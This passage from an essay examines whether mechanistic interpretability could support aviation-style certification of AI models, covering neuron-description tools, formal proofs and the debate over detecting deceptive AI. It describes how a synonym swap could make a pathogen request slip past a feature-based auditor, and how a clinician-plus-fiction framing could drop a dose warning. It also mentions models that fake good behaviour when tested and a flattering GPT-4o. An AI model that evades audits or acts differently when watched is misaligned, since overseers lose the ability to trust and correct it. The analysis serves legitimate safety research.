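| Automates a check, and its results also justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Automates a check, so it could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A model that describes neurons doesn't write any of the aircraft software. It belongs in the bottom row if it only replaces the person who would have read the weights, and in the middle row if the developer also uses its descriptions to justify skipping structural coverage.

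At TQL-5, the developer states what the tool must do and where it will run, then tests that it does so. Nobody has to examine the tool's code. This weakens the objection that certifiers could not trust one network's descriptions of another without first interpreting the network that produced them, which is itself unreadable.

It is harder to specify what a tool that describes neurons must do than what a code coverage tool must do. A coverage tool has to report every line that the tests didn't run, and its developer can try it on small programs with known answers. "Write an accurate description" is too vague to test. A usable requirement would include numbers, for instance that each description must predict at least 97% of the neuron's strong firings and wrongly predict a strong firing on at most one passage in 10,000.

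Published tools fall well short of fully describing a network. In EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations*, machine-written descriptions of learned features predicted which inputs activated a feature with a balanced accuracy of 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy could drop below 40% for less active features.

A better tool might pass. If the developer drew 3,000 descriptions at random and found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below one in 1,000. Giving each description the eight-hour check would take about 12 working years, which a team could manage. But up to 459 of the model's descriptions could still be wrong, and the errors might be concentrated in rarely active neurons, which may matter most on unusual inputs. Qualification also applies to a specific version of a tool, so a developer who used a commercial model would need the provider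 to keep that version available.

### From described neurons to a claim about the system

Even if the tool qualifies and every description is right, the evidence still comes mostly from strong firings on sampled text, while a certifier worries about rare inputs. If a dangerous pattern of firing never appeared in a sample of 10 billion tokens, then by the rule of three it could still occur as often as once in 3.3 billion tokens. In a service that processed a trillion tokens a day, that would be 300 times a day. Even this estimate assumes that the sample resembles ordinary use and that nobody is trying to trigger the pattern.

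Small changes in wording can alter which features an auditor sees. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active learned features before and after. In a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, only about 11 of the 20 remained, on average across layers, after the most disruptive replacements they found. In their illustration, slightly rewording a request about culturing a pathogen makes the active features concern workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

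The autoencoder may not be the only cause of the instability, because GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word replacements. Neurons are part of the model itself, so their readings might be steadier, but this would need to be tested in the same way.

Accurate descriptions of individual neurons also don't, by themselves, establish how the whole system behaves. As a simplified example, suppose a model leaves out a safety warning about a drug dose whenever a certain score is above zero. One neuron fires if the patient is a child and lowers the score by 3. Another fires if the user seems to be a clinician and raises it by 2. A third fires on fiction and also raises it by 2. The model is required to give the warning whenever the patient is a child.

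| Child | Clinician | Fiction | Score | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | −3 | Given |
| Yes | Yes | No | −1 | Given |
| Yes | No | Yes | −1 | Given |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Left out |

All three descriptions are correct, and each neuron seems reasonable by itself. The model still breaks the requirement when a user who seems to be a clinician asks for a story about treating a child. To find this failure, a reviewer has to know how much each neuron contributes and think of that combination. With 30 such neurons, there are more than a billion combinations. Ordinary code has combinations too, but a programmer usually writes the decision in one place, where a reviewer can see which conditions it contains.

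In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. They divide the work into splitting the network into parts, describing what the parts do and how they interact, and testing the descriptions. They also argue that networks don't naturally divide into neurons. The 2026 results on neurons challenge that claim, but a list of neurons still leaves out most of the interactions. testingthewaters suggests checking whether an explanation of a model's behaviour helps a person predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would.

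Finally, reviewers could know what a neuron does without knowing whether that behavior was intended. The requirements for a medical assistant will not mention a neuron that raises the score of "eighties" after certain years. Reviewers would question a line of code that no requirement covered, and in a network they would have to question hundreds of thousands of neurons. Removing neurons one at a time would resolve few of these cases, because other neurons often compensate for the missing one.

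A developer could try to close the gap by turning each description into a derived requirement, one that doesn't follow from a higher-level requirement. DO-178C allows derived requirements but requires developers to send them to the people responsible for the system's safety assessment. In this case there would be 458,752 to send. The exercise would also be circular, because a requirement copied from what a neuron does will always match the neuron.

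The list could still suggest some questions for the certifier. If a neuron's description read "fires when the user appears to be a tester", the certifier could ask what the neuron was for and test the model with that neuron switched off.

### The argument over high reliability

Much of the wider debate about interpretability is about this same gap between knowing a lot about a model and being sure of it. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that any account short enough for people to use could cover what matters for safety. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph. Compression that keeps the general patterns loses the exceptions, and risks often arise from those exceptions.

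At 20 words per neuron, a list describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would run to about 9 million words, or 55 megabytes of text. The model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes, some 300 times as much. Like the list, source code is easier to read than the thing it describes, but a compiler can turn it back into a program that does the same thing. This gives a reviewer some confidence that the code omits nothing important. Neuron descriptions don't give a reviewer that confidence, because nobody could rebuild the network from them.

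Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. They cite saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that matter to a model but barely changed when researchers randomized some of the model's layers. They also cite a months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which found a group of neurons involved in one task, but those neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. This evidence is dated because it predates the 2026 work on neurons and on auditing, but the point about exceptions doesn't depend on it.

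Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reached a related conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He accepts that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour in tests, and that faking its internal processes seems much harder. But he thinks people who find hope in this hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Showing that a model contains no mechanism for deception means proving a negative, and he asks whether an investigator would need to understand 90% of the model, 99% or 99.99%.

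One reader replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything that might be hidden there. This is a good idea in principle, because the certifier would then be assessing something people had understood. Another reader objected that existing explanations address only tiny parts of models and account for perhaps 20–50% of those parts. The understood part would also have to work about as well as the whole model, or nobody would want to use it.

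Nanda's claim is mainly about AI far more capable than people. He says he isn't very confident in it, partly because future AI systems that do research might inspect models in more detail than any human team could. He still wants interpretability among the safeguards, since its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks interpreting networks is impossible, but a certifier has to decide now whether to certify a particular network.

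Potts conceded that he knew of no case in which interpretability had clearly made AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without any publicly known analysis of the model's internals. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests start to fail. The auditing experiments of 2026 offer better evidence that examining internals can help, but they tested for faults that researchers had planted.

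### Proofs built on explanations

A proof would address Nanda's question about the part nobody understands, because it has to allow for everything that part could do. Formal verification normally works from the weights without any explanation of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an explanation could shorten such proofs.

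"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has a single attention head, which copies the numbers it attends to and gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 48, for example, 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as 48, and the model outputs 50.

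Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy exactly. Shorter proofs can use an explanation of how the model works to avoid most of that computation, but they must assume the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out.

| Proof | What it relies on | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
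| Cubic | The model's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The head's preference for larger numbers as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Most simplified | Approximations to the attention and to the direct path from input to output | 2 million | 28.3% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the accuracy that the researchers could prove changes. The cubic proof is impressive because it takes about four million times less work than brute force, yet the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The lower rows show how much provable accuracy is lost when an explanation is only nearly right.

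Gross and colleagues found that small errors were the main obstacle, because a proof must allow for them combining in the worst possible way. Suppose an explanation is off by 10% in each of 32 layers. If the errors are random and partly cancel, the total error is about √32 × 10%, or 57%. If each error multiplies the effect of the last, the total can reach 1.1³² − 1, or about 20 times the original signal. The model may behave like the first case, but unless somebody can show why, the proof has to allow for the second and proves nothing useful. A dictionary of descriptions that are each 90% right would have the same problem.

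These models also have no MLP neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a small ReLU network that adds numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had found a human-readable algorithm for the task but treated the MLP as a black box.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tried to prove the accuracy of 100 networks that learned to combine ways of shuffling five objects. The proof based on the researchers' best explanation gave an accuracy bound near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others. Many of the networks with a 0% bound did not fit the explanation. A failed proof could therefore help a certifier detect an explanation that sounds convincing but is wrong.

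Circuits found by ordinary testing can fail in a similar way. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched small image classifiers for circuits that gave nearly the same output as the whole network. They first checked agreement on sample images, then used a solver to test whether the agreement held for every small change to those images. They also built other circuits with the solver checking each step.

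| Type of image | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Average parts, sampled | Average parts, proved | Average time to build a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The circuits proved by the solver held in every case and were only slightly larger than those found by sampling, so sampling had usually missed a few parts that mattered. A certifier could reasonably require proof by the solver for a small network.

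For language models, Ladner and Althoff propose checking one block at a time. Each block's proof assumes that its inputs stay within certain ranges, which the previous block's proof has to establish. The proofs would together cover the whole model if these ranges matched, but the ranges don't match yet. In one layer of GPT-2, the range the method could handle was about five times too small. Even after they retrained the autoencoder to be easier to verify, only two or three of its top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording.

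In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) changed a model the size of GPT-2 to get a complete proof for one circuit, whose task was to close a quotation with the right kind of mark. A search for a small circuit had found one with 17 connections that was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For the similar task of closing brackets, the only circuit with a perfect score kept all 144 attention heads.

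Somani then replaced two attention heads with short readable programs, adjusted only the weights attached to those programs, and found a circuit with three connections. A solver confirmed that it chose correctly on all 1,280 listed prompts and that each connection was necessary for some of them. It also confirmed that the choice would survive small disturbances to the final residual stream. If *g* is the correct mark's lead over the other mark, and *u* and *v* are the two marks' output weights, the largest safe change to each number in the stream is

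$$\rho = \frac{g}{\sum_j |u_j - v_j|}$$

A lead of 3 and a sum of 150, for example, would give 0.02. The smallest value across the real prompts was about 0.015.

Somani concludes that "we must build the object we can verify". The proof applies only to the altered model and the listed prompts, and a solver found an unlisted prompt that the circuit gets wrong. The proof also doesn't cover everything the altered model does. Before the programs were added, the model closed 1,256 of the 1,280 quotations correctly with both heads switched off, so it had another way of doing the task. The altered model still has that other way, and the proof doesn't cover it.
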